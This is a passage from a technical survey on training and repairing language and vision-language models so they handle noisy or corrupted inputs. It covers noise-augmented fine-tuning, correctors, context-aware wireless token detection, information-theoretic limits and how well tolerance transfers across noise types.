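The special training barely lowered scores on clean pictures. LLaVA-1.5 lost 0.3 points on science questions and 33 out of 1,879 on MME, and Qwen2.5-VL lost 15 out of 2,279 on MME. But the gain in tolerance was modest. Noise lowered the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL's score by 26.8 points and the specially trained one's by 25.7. For LLaVA-1.5, training reduced the drop from 6.6 points to 5.2. Much of the improvement on damaged pictures, especially for Qwen2.5-VL, came from the model being better on all pictures.

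It is also unclear how much the noise contributed, because the method both damages the visual tokens and gives them their own training target, which ordinary training lacks. The target applies only to damaged tokens, and the main comparisons do not include a version with the target but no damage. Versions with only noise or only masks did somewhat worse than the combination.

The individual losses seem to depend on one another. In shorter runs with LoRA, the full method scored 2.3% above ordinary training. Versions without one or both of the last two losses scored below ordinary training, as did a version that picked the damaged tokens at random. Recovering clean features was therefore not enough on its own, as Li and colleagues also found in the vision encoder. The decoder worked best at layer 16 of 32. Placing it at layer 8 or 32 gave average scores about 3% lower.

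### Adding captions instead of noise

Ryan and colleagues use no damaged inputs in training. They start from the observation that an image can make up for faults in the text, and vice versa. If a question contains the non-word "sknuks" and the picture shows a skunk, the model can use the picture to work out what the writer meant. This works only if the image and text share information, and most training data for vision-language models is designed to avoid such overlap so that the model has to look at the picture.

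They describe this with a formula that splits the information that a picture and a text give about the answer:

I = R + U_picture + U_text + S.

R is the information that the picture and the text share, the two U terms are the information found in only one of them, and S is the information that emerges only when they are combined, as with a joke that needs both the drawing and its caption. Adding a description of the picture to the text should turn some of U_picture into R. On a collection of memes, doing so raised the estimated R in the training data from 0.06 to 0.23 and lowered U_picture from 0.35 to 0.17. On a collection of humorous videos, where S dominates, adding descriptions did not increase R.

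In the main experiment, small models were fine-tuned with LoRA on about 984,000 examples, with captions added to none, 25% or 50% of them. Their wrong answers on HallusionBench, a test with misleading pictures and questions, were then sorted by cause. When half of the examples had captions, errors caused by the picture fell by 38.3% on average across the three smallest models, while errors caused by the text rose by 15.2% and errors with mixed causes by 42.9%.

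Most of the errors therefore moved from one category to another. In the 2-billion-parameter model, errors caused by the picture fell from 349 to 156, but mixed errors rose from 275 to 404, and the total fell 8%, from 688 to 631. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the total fell from 612 to 604, and errors caused by the picture increased.

On GQA images with noisy pixels, the models trained with captions generally kept a larger share of their clean accuracy than the others. However, a model can also raise this share by doing worse on clean images. A model that falls from 60% to 48% loses one fifth of its accuracy, while one that falls from 50% to 45% loses only one tenth, even though the second model is less accurate on both clean and noisy images.

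Clean accuracy changed a great deal between runs. With captions on a quarter of the examples, accuracy at reading text in photos fell from 38.4% to 21.9% for the smallest model and from 43.0% to 27.2% for the largest. With captions on half of them, the largest model recovered to 42.6%. Its accuracy on visual maths problems rose from 16.7% to 32.7% with captions on a quarter of the examples and to 35.0% with captions on half. These swings suggest that the runs differed in more than the amount of shared information, and one run per setting is too few to separate that factor from the others. Captions are easy to add and may well help a model that relies too heavily on a poor picture, but anyone who uses them should check separately that the model can still read text in images.

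## Repairing the input first, or tuning the model

A corrector is a separate program or model that repairs a damaged input before it reaches the main model. The corrector doesn't change the main model's weights, so it also works with models that users cannot fine-tune.

In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) imitated the mistakes of real writers, such as missing accents, misspellings and wrong endings, and compared two ways of handling them. The first was to train each task's model on a mixture of clean text and text containing these mistakes. The second was to leave the model unchanged and run its input through a grammar corrector. Training on noise worked better for translation from Czech to English, where they had a very large collection of sentence pairs. The corrector worked better for grammatical analysis and for finding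 names, where they had little training data.

They also tested translation on 2,223 sentences that real users had typed into a translation website. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Sentences as typed | Sentences corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Corrector, then ordinary model | 44.1 | 50.4 |
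| Model trained on noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |

Flawless correction would have added 7.6 points to the ordinary model's score. The corrector added 0.8 points and training on noise added 3.7, but each lowered the score on clean text by about half a point.

Náplava and colleagues expected this pattern. A model with few examples has trouble learning the task and the repair together, while a large model with plenty of data can learn both and avoids a corrector's needless changes. But the tasks differed in more than the amount of data. Grammatical analysis includes finding a word's dictionary form, which requires the right letters, whereas translation often requires only a rough understanding of the text. This may be partly why the corrector did better on grammatical analysis.

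### Weighing the signal against the context

A grammar corrector sees only the text that arrived. A radio receiver also knows which other words the signal could have stood for, and Bayes' rule combines this knowledge with the context. For each candidate token w, the receiver computes

score(w) = P(y | w) · P(w | the other tokens)

and picks the candidate with the highest score. The first factor measures how well the received signal y fits w. With Gaussian noise it is proportional to exp(−‖y − h·s(w)‖²/σ²), where s(w) is the series of radio symbols that the sender would have used for w, h is the strength of the path and σ² is the noise power. The second factor comes from a masked language model such as BERT, which hides one position in a text and computes a probability for every token that could stand there, using the words on both sides.

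Suppose that a sender transmits "The tour leaves from the harbour" and the last token arrives damaged. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Fit with the signal | Probability in context | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| onion | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.1% |
| harbour | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 93.7% |
| station | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 6.2% |

"Onion" is the most likely word based on the signal alone, perhaps because its token number differs from that of "harbour" in one badly received bit. Based on the context alone, "station" is the most likely. Multiplying the two probabilities ranks the correct word, "harbour", first.

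In practice the other tokens are uncertain too, so an exact calculation would have to add up every possible version of the rest of the text. With 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,522, that is 30,522 to the power of 127. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Iterative Token Detection and Masked Transmission for Wireless Token Communication*, replace the sum with a shortcut that treats the current best guess as correct:

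1. Pick every token from the signal alone.
2. Hide each position in turn and compute BERT's probabilities from the other tokens.
3. Multiply these by the fit with the signal and pick the best candidate at each position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated text.

This raised the similarity between the received and original text by up to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match, on parliamentary speeches sent over a simulated fading link. The gains had nearly stopped after five rounds. The shortcut is weakest when many tokens are wrong at the start, because BERT then computes its probabilities from incorrect neighbouring tokens.

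In the follow-up, *Context-Aware Wireless Token Communication via Joint Token Masking and Detection*, the receiver stops updating a token once one candidate is almost certain, which saves computation with almost no loss of quality. The sender also runs BERT, leaves out tokens the receiver should be able to guess, and uses the saved power to send the others. On the parliamentary speeches, it left out 78% of tokens on average at 0 decibels and 12% at 15 decibels.

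The full system's output was up to 1.77 times as similar to the original text as the output of detection from the signal alone. The system also did better than a receiver that took its context from GPT-2, which uses only the preceding words, and a network with BERT's structure trained to correct the received tokens in a single step. That network is the closest to an ordinary corrector, since it receives the best guess at each position but not the alternatives. The comparison is not quite even, because only the full system changed what the sender transmitted. Its similarity was still only 0.42 at 0 decibels and 0.70 at 5, so the text it restored on a poor link was often far from the original.

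### Feeding the channel's doubts into the model

*Dual-Stage Channel-Posterior Integration for MLM-Aided Token Communications* describes a method that repairs the input in one pass. The receiver first computes, for each bit, how much more likely one value is than the other. It treats a token as doubtful if the odds for any of its bits are below about 55 to 1.

A masked model would normally get a mask marker at that position, which throws away everything the signal revealed. Here the receiver feeds in a weighted average of the candidates' embeddings instead,

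e = Σ q(v) e(v),

where q(v) is each candidate's fit with the signal, rescaled so that all the values add up to one. In the example, the blend would be about 66% "onion", 33% "harbour" and 1% "station". After the model's single pass, the receiver adds ω log q(v) to each candidate's output score. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the link gets worse, because a poor signal then deserves less trust.

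Strictly speaking, this counts the same evidence twice, since the signal has already influenced the model's output through the blended input. The case for the method therefore rests on its results. In tests with four masked models at three noise levels, using the signal at both the input and the output gave the best similarity in 10 of 12 combinations. Using it only at the output was slightly better in the other two.

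The researchers also compared the method with three others that use language models to repair text, on short image captions with plain Gaussian noise. At 0 decibels, the new method reached a similarity of 0.65 and the others 0.46 to 0.59. At 5 decibels, all four were between 0.95 and 0.97. All of the language models were very small, so larger ones might change the order. The researchers argue that one pass takes less computation than several rounds, but they compare only how computation grows with the length of the text, not measured running times.

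These methods need the probabilities of individual bits. A phone's radio chip computes these probabilities but usually passes on only the final bit values, so a company that runs a chatbot on a distant server doesn't receive them. The methods therefore suit whoever controls the receiver, while everyone else needs a corrector that works from the text alone.

### Correctors that read only the text

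Panebianco, Beritelli and colleagues, in *BER-Driven Semantic Resilience and Receiver-Side Recovery for Text Communication*, tested a ready-made spelling corrector based on T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They flipped bits at random in 50 English sentences stored as 8-bit characters. The corrector lowered the word error rate from 6.0% to 3.1% at a bit error rate of 0.001, and from 38.6% to 26.4% at 0.01. Although it was made for ordinary misspellings, it evidently also fixed some of the errors caused by bit flips.

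A corrector can also learn from text sent over the link itself. *Semantic-Aware Data-Aided Channel Estimation with Large Language Models for MIMO Systems* fine-tunes Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 20,000 pairs of received and original text from a simulated radio link. At 5 decibels, 5.7% of the bits arrived wrong, which would corrupt more than a third of all characters if the flips were independent.

The researchers wanted to measure the link more accurately, not to answer questions. A receiver normally does this with pilots, which are symbols it knows in advance. Text recovered with certainty can serve as additional pilots, but a wrong letter distorts the measurement. The experiment is therefore a demanding test of whether a corrector's changes are right.

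When the receiver used every correction unchecked, the measurement was worse than with the pilots alone, probably partly because some corrections changed a word's length and so shifted all the letters after it. The researchers then lined up the two texts letter by letter and accepted a changed symbol only if it was reasonably consistent with the received signal. At 5 decibels, this check accepted about a fifth of the changes, and 71 to 79% of those were right. A looser check accepted half of the changes, and most of those were wrong. With the stricter check, the measurement was better than one based on all the symbols the receiver decoded correctly by itself.

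Fine-tuning was essential. At 1 decibel, 90% of the symbols selected with the fine-tuned model were correct, compared with 64% for the original Qwen3-8B, which left many of the errors in place.

### Fixing wrong tokens without spoiling right ones

Every corrector risks changing words that were correct. *DSL-LLaDA* measures this risk together with the benefit. It starts from LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to fill in masked tokens, and trains it for another 1,000 steps on noisy embeddings. Each token's embedding e becomes

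z = γe + √γ·ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and γ sets the signal-to-noise ratio. A converter then turns z into a weighted mixture of token embeddings. When γ is close to zero, the mixture resembles the mask marker. When γ is large, it is almost exactly the right token, and in between it often resembles a random wrong one. The model must always predict the original token.

Training with noisy context teaches the model that a visible token can be wrong, because the model can lower its loss only by checking each token against the others. In mask-only training, every visible token is correct, so the model learns to rely on all of them and later relies on a wrong token as much as on a correct one. This explains why, in the earlier gap-filling test, models trained on noisy context lost accuracy more slowly than mask-only models as the number of wrong surrounding tokens increased. The paper reports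 that they lost accuracy at roughly half the rate, though the advantage was smaller at the heaviest corruption.

A version trained on random wrong tokens, without Gaussian noise, resisted the damage about as well, so for this test it matters only that the training data include wrong tokens. However, the two versions differ greatly in how well they correct errors. The table shows results from a test on 1,000 encyclopaedia texts in which random tokens replaced 10% of the originals. The last column is calculated from the other two.

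| Model | Wrong tokens fixed | Correct tokens kept | Errors left per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Original LLaDA | 15.0% | 87.7% | 196 |
| Trained on random tokens | 69.3% | 80.8% | 204 |
| Trained on noisy embeddings | 66.1% | 95.0% | 79 |

The model trained on random tokens fixed the most errors, but its output had twice as many errors as its input because it also changed a fifth of the correct tokens. The model trained on noisy embeddings kept more than 98% of correct tokens at every corruption rate in a smaller test on 100 texts, and 93 to 95% in the larger test.

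That difference of a few points determines whether the corrector is worth running. If a model fixes 66% of wrong tokens and spoils 5% of correct ones, it adds more errors than it removes whenever fewer than about 7% of the tokens are wrong. With the smaller test's figures, the threshold is about 1.5%. At a bit error rate of 0.001, about 1.7% of 17-bit tokens arrive wrong, so a corrector allowed to rewrite any token would be close to useless or harmful. A receiver that marks doubtful tokens from the signal, as the one-pass method does, could let the corrector change only those.

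### Fluent repairs that are wrong

The errors a corrector leaves or introduces are often harder to notice than the original damage. In one example from the link with the Qwen3-8B corrector, the model changed the received word "awound" to "about", though the sender had probably written "around". The check against the signal rejected the new letters, but without it nothing in the sentence would have looked wrong.

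Context helps least with numbers, negations and names. Panebianco and colleagues give two examples: "administer 10 mg" becomes "administer 100 mg", and "do not enter the electrical room" loses its "not". Both altered messages are good English. The Bayesian rule has the same weakness. Suppose the signal gives "10" a likelihood of 0.45 and "100" a likelihood of 0.40, while the language model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 in this context. The products are 0.009 and 0.012, so the receiver picks the wrong dose. But it can also calculate that its choice has only a 57% chance of being right, and request the message again. A corrector that returns only text omits this probability. For safety-critical messages, Panebianco and colleagues suggest that openly signalling uncertainty may be better than a confident reconstruction.

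Names are harder to recover because a language model favours words that were common in its training data. *Robust Transmission of Punctured Text with Large Language Model-based Recovery* (Park, Noh and Yang, 2025) gives the example of an older system, trained on parliamentary speeches, that got "Steven" and "caramel" wrong because neither word occurred in those speeches.

A cautious corrector instead leaves errors unfixed. In *DSL-LLaDA*, the main model fixed 49% of artificial misspellings, scanning errors and sound-alike words, but only 3% of the names and numbers that the researchers had swapped for plausible alternatives. The version trained on random tokens fixed 30% of those swaps but also spoiled 8% of the correct tokens around them. The paper does not present the model as a general corrector of facts.

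Most results on wireless repair are scores for overall similarity of meaning. These scores barely change when a dose in the text becomes ten times larger, so they are a poor measure of how often such errors occur. Counting wrong numbers, names and negations separately would be more useful to anyone who plans to act on the repaired text.

Sometimes the receiver can't work out what was lost, so the only remedy is to change the message before sending it. Hu, Wang and Li (2026), in *Token Encoding for Semantic Recovery*, point out that if "a cartoon rabbit riding a red bicycle on the grass" loses "rabbit", many other words would fit. In their system, TokCode, a language model rewrites the description before sending so that any surviving part conveys more of the meaning, without using more tokens. The receiver then generates a picture from whatever arrives. When only 20 to 50% of the tokens survived,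 the pictures were 14 to 22% more similar to the intended ones than with the best repair at the receiver. A loose paraphrase is good enough for generating this kind of picture, but rewriting is riskier for a prompt that contains exact figures.

### Which approach to choose

A corrector is the only option when the main model is closed. Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, without any training. The sender left out characters that were easy to guess, such as the first "a" in "caramel", and the receiver marked the gaps before the model filled them. Known gaps are easier to repair than wrong letters, but the same approach applies to both. A user can also have a closed model clean its own input, which helped on the disorderly maths problems of *GSM-Noise*.

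A tuned model answers as fast as the original, but repairing the input first adds delay. A corrector such as Qwen3-8B has to rewrite the whole text one token at a time before the main model can start, which takes about 1,000 sequential steps for a 1,000-token prompt. Masked models are much faster because they process all positions together. The iterative method needs up to five rounds, each with a separate copy of the text for every hidden position, although a chip can process the copies in parallel.

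Both approaches can worsen results on clean inputs, and in the translation test they did so about equally. If a matching checksum, for example, shows that an input is intact, the receiver can avoid this harm by skipping the corrector or switching off a tuned model's LoRA matrices. Typed text has no such check, so a corrector for typos has to be conservative on every input.

A more recent comparison by Li and colleagues, using damaged photographs, also slightly favours changing the model for accuracy. Small modules inside the vision encoder helped a little, while a separate restoration program did more harm than good. Neither this comparison nor the one from 2021 used flipped bits or lost packets.

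The 2021 rule that correction suits small datasets may also apply less now. It was based on the assumption that a model has to learn its task from those few examples. A modern language model can already do most tasks before fine-tuning, so it needs to learn less from a small dataset. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can still more easily damage the model's other abilities, which a corrector leaves untouched.

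A designer can use both a corrector and fine-tuning. But the main model would then read repaired text, where obvious garbling is rare and more of the remaining errors are plausible wrong words. Fine-tuning it on uncorrected text would prepare it for the wrong kind of error. It would make more sense to run the training inputs through the corrector first and fine-tune the model on the result.

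## What training on noise can and cannot teach

A fine-tuned model learns to cope with the errors in its training data, but only within limits that can be stated exactly using probability theory. Some of the information lost to noise cannot be recovered, however long the training lasts. A model can also fully meet its training objective on corrupted inputs and still handle clean ones badly.

### The best answer to a damaged input

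Let x be the clean input, y the input that arrives and t the correct answer. Noise-augmented fine-tuning shows the model pairs of y and t and lowers the average of −log q(t | y), where q is the model's probability. With unlimited data, this average equals

H(t | y) + the average of KL(P(t | y) ‖ q(t | y)).

The first term, the conditional entropy, measures how uncertain the answer remains once y is known, and training cannot change it. The second is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Training therefore drives the model towards

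P(t | y) = Σₓ P(t | x) P(x | y), where P(x | y) is proportional to P(y | x) P(x).

Here P(t | x) describes the task, P(x) is how common each clean input is, and P(y | x) describes the channel. If the channel changes, the best answer to the same corrupted input y can change too.

Suppose 90% of order forms ask for 4 items and the rest ask for 6. In the common 8-bit encoding, these digits differ in one bit, and for simplicity only that bit can flip. If it flips 5% of the time, a received "6" is really a 6 with probability 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or 68%. If it flips 20% of the time, the probability is only 31%. The best policy is then to always assume 4, which is right for 90% of noisy forms, compared with 80% for trusting the received digit. More training on the noisy forms only brings the model closer to this policy, which gets every 6 wrong on clean forms.

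Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced random pixels in pictures of handwritten digits. A small network did best when about the same share of pixels had been replaced in training as in testing, whatever that share was. This is one reason to match the training noise to the real channel.

### What the received input still contains

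The data-processing inequality is I(t; y) ≤ I(t; x), where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. No later processing of y can restore information about t that the channel removed from the input x.

A single bit sent through a binary symmetric channel with flip rate p keeps at most (1 − 2p)² of the information it carried about anything else (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015, *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*). An erasure channel that loses a share ε of bits keeps exactly 1 − ε of that information, as *Bipartite Bound Information Exists* (2026) proves in an appendix. At a rate of 0.1, erasures leave 90% of the information, while flips leave at most 64% because the receiver doesn't know which bits were flipped.

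The inequality does not cover information stored in the model's weights, such as the missing words of a damaged quotation, which the model can fill in. It also does not cover information that y still holds but the model fails to use. The invisible control characters that Zhuo and colleagues inserted into maths problems removed no information, so training could in principle recover all the accuracy lost there.

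### Parity, majority and prose

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If every string is equally likely, it is impossible to tell from the other bits whether a given bit has flipped. The best guess at the original parity is the parity of the received bits, which is right whenever the number of flips is even.

To find how often that happens, count each intact bit as +1 and each flipped bit as −1. The product is +1 for an even number of flips and −1 for an odd number. Each factor averages (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so the product of n independent factors averages (1 − 2p)ⁿ, and

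P(parity is right) = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2.

At p = 0.1, this is 0.756 for three bits and 0.554 for ten, barely better than tossing a coin. A larger model or more data would not help.

The same flips reduce accuracy far less on other tasks. The table shows the chance of a correct answer at p = 0.1 when the receiver computes the answer directly from the bits that arrive.

| What the receiver wants to know | 3 bits | 9 bits | Very many bits |
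|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of independent bits | 0.756 | 0.567 | 0.500 |
| Majority of independent bits | 0.864 | 0.824 | 0.795 |
| One bit, sent repeatedly | 0.972 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Flipping one bit always changes the parity, but it changes the majority only when the vote is close. Repetition does best because the extra bits add no new content and can all be used to check one another.

Prose contains a lot of such confirmation. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) cite the classic estimate that English is about 80% redundant, with each letter carrying roughly 1 bit of information out of a possible 4.8, and note that probabilities from language models later confirmed it.

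Context restores some parts of a text better than others. Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, deleted parts of BBC news passages and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rebuild the text. They compared deletion rules ranging from dropping characters at fixed intervals to removing the tokens that GPT-2 found easiest to predict. Under a rule that first stripped spaces and vowels, the rebuilt text contained 91% of the original mentions of names and similar items when 60% of the characters were left, but only 26% when 30% were left. Under a rule that removed whole words, guided by word frequency, the figures were 80% and 54%. In one passage cut to half its length, Gemini rebuilt "general election" as "general Kennedy". The sender chose these deletions, so random losses in a channel could give different figures.

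A typical prompt mixes these cases. Its general topic is like the repeated bit, but the answer to a sum can depend on every digit, as parity depends on every bit.

### Why practice with gaps may not help with wrong tokens

The formula explains why the mask-only models in *DSL-LLaDA* relied on wrong tokens as much as on correct ones. Masking is an erasure channel, where P(y | x) is zero for any clean text x that disagrees with a visible token, so the best predictor treats every visible token as correct.

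Suppose "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy" appear equally often in the training texts. A model trained on erasures learns to complete "Paris" with "France". Erasures could not turn either text into "Paris, Italy", so this training does not constrain the model's response if a substitution produces that input. If the training had included substitutions, equally likely in either word, the formula would give each clean text a probability of one half, and the model would learn those probabilities.

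Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA, which fill in gaps in text, are a direct test of this argument. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) points out that their loss covers only the masked positions, so visible tokens get no direct supervision.

In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaDA on computer code in two ways that differed only in the objective. They trained one version only to predict masked tokens. For the other, they also replaced 10% of the visible tokens with random ones and trained the model to predict the originals. They then put one wrong token into each of a set of working programs and checked whether the model gave that token the lowest probability in the program.

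| Model | Wrong token ranked least likely | Programs repaired after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA | 16.5% | 55.1% |
| Tuned on masks | 15.2% | 60.0% |
| Tuned on masks and wrong tokens | 60.8% | 72.5% |

The first column of results covers one collection of programs, and the second averages over four. On average across the four, tuning on masks alone raised detection from 17.3% to 39.3%, while the other version reached 69.1%. That version kept only about half of its lead in detection when the wrong tokens were plausible under the original model.

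*Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) found that, among models trained from scratch, only those that had seen some random tokens in training could correct their own output. A model trained only with masking made its samples worse when it tried to correct them.

However, a model trained only to fill gaps may still detect substitutions. *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a pretrained masked model gave clearly lower probabilities to tokens the researchers had swapped in than to correct ones. A model that has learned which words belong together can apply that knowledge to visible tokens, even though its training never required it to. Because this ability is only a by-product of training on gaps, a trainer who expects substitutions should include them in the training data.

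### When clean accuracy need not fall

The order-form example suggests that tolerance must cost clean accuracy, but this is true only if the model can't tell clean inputs from damaged ones. Let s be the noise level, which varies from input to input. The best predictor is then

P(t | y) = Σₛ P(s | y) P(t | y, s),

an average of the best predictors for each noise level, weighted by how likely that level is given y. If y is obviously clean, nearly all the weight goes to the predictor for clean inputs.

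Suppose the digit is now part of a longer message, and that noisy messages have a flip rate of 20% while clean ones have none. If the rest of the message makes it 99% certain that the message is clean, a received "6" has a 98% probability of being a 6. In a visibly garbled message, the probability is still 31%. One model can therefore accept the digit as received in messages that look clean and correct for likely noise in garbled ones, losing accuracy on clean messages only in the rare cases when it misjudges them.

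Shen (2026), in *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, uses the same kind of average for Gaussian noise and studies how precisely the noise level can be estimated from a single noisy vector. For signals with a simple structure, the best achievable squared error is of the order of 1/d + k²/d², where d is the number of entries and k measures the signal's complexity. With 4,096 entries, the complexity term becomes the larger one when k exceeds about 64. Even a long vector may not give a precise estimate, because variation in a complex signal can look like noise. The result assumes that the distribution of clean signals is known and that some noise is always present, so it supports the principle but does not guarantee that a language model can estimate the noise level of its input.

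*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) shows that fitting a simple regression model to additional altered examples can raise its error on ordinary inputs when data is limited. This cannot happen if the original and additional examples together vary in every possible direction. Some fine-tuned models could therefore have lost clean accuracy because they had too little data, as well as because some inputs are hard to tell apart.

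### Transformers that learned the wrong function

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, tested whether transformers can learn a clean rule from noisy inputs alone. They drew random strings of bits, computed the right answer for each string, and then flipped each bit with a fixed probability. They trained the transformers on the noisy strings, paired with the original answers, and tested them on clean strings.

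Training on noisy examples worked well for some functions. From 2,000 such examples, the networks learned the majority of 5 bits hidden among 20 or 40, and of 3 bits hidden among 50. Some also learned the parity of 4 bits hidden among 20, though many runs failed. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, did much worse on both majority and parity.

For parity and for the majority of an odd number of bits, the function itself is also the best predictor from noisy inputs, so minimising the loss on noisy data leads to the clean rule. Most functions lack this property. On random functions of a few bits, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but often got clean ones wrong, and they did worse the further the best noisy predictor was from the true function.

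The majority of an even number of bits shows how this happens. Suppose there are four bits and a tie counts as 1. If 0001 arrives and each bit flips with probability 0.1, the clean string had at least two ones with probability 25%, so the best guess is 0, as on clean data. At a flip rate of 0.32, that probability is 54% and the best guess becomes 1. The best predictor then answers 0 only for 0000, so it is wrong on the 4 of 16 clean strings that have a single 1. Transformers typically failed to learn this function when the four bits were hidden among 30.

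Peters and colleagues attribute the failures to simplicity bias, the tendency of transformers to learn functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit flips. In a random function of many bits, one flip changes the output half the time. By their formula, one flip changes the output of the best predictor from noisy inputs about 43% of the time when noise flips bits at a rate of 0.1, and about 24% of the time at a rate of 0.3. Noise therefore makes a simpler function optimal, and transformers already tend to learn simple functions.

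Most of these failures can be explained without the bias, though, because a network with no such bias would also move away from the true function if another one had a lower loss. To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues built a "trap", a function that was almost as accurate on noisy inputs as a much simpler one. Transformers learned the simpler function. When the researchers added a reward for complexity to the loss, some networks learned the true function, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it comes from one function. The reward did not help with the four-bit majority, where the simpler function was clearly more accurate on noisy data.

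### From bit strings to pretrained models

The experiment differs from fine-tuning a language model. The networks typically had about 32,000 parameters and started from random weights, so they had no knowledge of the clean rule to preserve. They also never saw a clean input. According to the survey of earlier theory in *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020), even unlimited data may not identify the accurate rule when the input noise is unknown, although some simple rules become learnable if the flip rate is known. Someone who adds noise on purpose knows the rate and still has the clean inputs, so they can mix clean inputs into the training.

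Random bit strings are also an extreme case because every string is equally likely, so a damaged one looks like a clean one. The weights P(s | y) are therefore the same for every string, and the network must apply the same rule to all of them. Damage to a sentence, by contrast, is usually detectable. The mismatch also appeared mainly at flip rates above about 0.1. At a rate of 0.1, 83% of 17-bit tokens would arrive wrong. But word-level experiments often damage 10% or more of the words, so the flip rate alone does not rule out the problem there.

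A network trained on very noisy data can still learn something useful about clean data. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues replaced 80% of the pixels in the training pictures, their networks still classified about 70% or more of clean pictures correctly on three datasets. With even more noise, the networks behaved much like a rule that picks the class whose average picture is most similar to the input. That rule can tell digits apart well enough, but it would miss a small detail that changes the answer.

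The warning from Peters and colleagues therefore applies most directly to details that are easy to change and hard to check, such as a quantity, a dose or a missing "not". It also applies to larger models, since they can fit P(t | y) more closely. Clean examples in the training data help only if something in the input distinguishes them from noisy ones. If nothing does, the receiver can give the model the measured link quality, s, as Xiao and colleagues did for their transmitter and receiver. The model can then learn P(t | y, s) directly and rely on a "6" received over a good link.

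If the detail is lost, training can at best teach the model an accurate probability. A well-trained model would give its best guess at the parity of ten noisy bits a probability of about 55%, which is a good reason to ask for the message again. The usual training answers never include such a request, so the model will guess unless the trainer adds examples that do.

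## Whether tolerance carries over to unseen corruption

Trainers can seldom anticipate every kind of corruption a model will encounter. A model tuned on typos may later receive text with missing words, and one tuned on lost packets may receive wrong tokens that a checksum missed. Noise-augmented fine-tuning is much more useful if the resulting tolerance extends to kinds of noise that were not in the training data.

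### The transfer grid

The direct test is to train one model on each kind of noise, test every model on every kind, and write the scores in a grid. Let a(i, j) be the score of the model trained on noise i and tested on noise j, with 0 standing for clean text. A simple measure of transfer is

T(i → j) = [a(i, j) − a(0, j)] / [a(j, j) − a(0, j)].

The numerator is the gain on noise j from training on noise i, and the denominator is the gain from training on j itself. Suppose a model trained on clean text scores 40 on text with missing words. Training on missing words raises this to 70, and training on typos raises it to 46. Transfer from typos to missing words is then 6/30, or 20%. A value of 100% means that training on i helps with j as much as training on j does, and a negative value means that training on i lowers the score on j. The scores a(i, 0) show how much each kind of training lowers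 the score on clean text.

Many fine-tuning experiments, including those by Kojima and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, test models only on kinds of damage that the training data contained.

How far the test noise lies from the training noise also matters. The test may use

- a higher rate of the same noise
- another noise at the same scale, such as wrong letters after training on swapped letters
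- noise at another scale, such as missing words after training on wrong letters
- natural errors after training on artificial ones.

### Higher rates of the same noise

Tolerance seems to extend fairly well to higher rates of corruption. Garg and Beck's sequence model was right half the time at 40% damage before tuning, and at 90% damage after training with half of the numbers set to zero. They tested zeros and two kinds of wrong numbers, but do not give these figures separately for each type of damage. The figures probably refer to zeros, because the untuned model's scores with zeros also point to a threshold near 40%.

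Tolerance also carried over from light noise to heavy noise in other experiments. The model that Steger and colleagues trained on lightly split text lost little accuracy on heavily split text, and the image classifier that Itahara and colleagues trained with 40% dropout tolerated losses above 60%. Tolerance carries over less reliably from heavy noise to light noise. The small network of Ninkovic and colleagues was less accurate on a good link when they had trained it for a bad one.

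### A full grid for translation models

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested a full grid of training and test noise on text. They trained small networks to translate TED talk transcripts from French, German and Czech into English. The networks built each word's vector from its letters, using filters that scan six letters at a time.

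They used four kinds of artificial noise: swapping two adjacent letters inside a word, scrambling all its letters except the first and last, scrambling all of them, and replacing one letter with another from a neighbouring key. For human errors, they collected misspellings from corrections to Wikipedia and from learners' essays, then replaced every word that had a collected misspelling. This changed about 40% of the French words. The table gives BLEU scores for French.

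| Trained on | Clean | Swapped letters | Inner letters scrambled | All letters scrambled | Wrong keys | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Inner letters scrambled | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| All letters scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Wrong keys | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
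| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All scrambled + wrong keys | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| All scrambled + wrong keys + human errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

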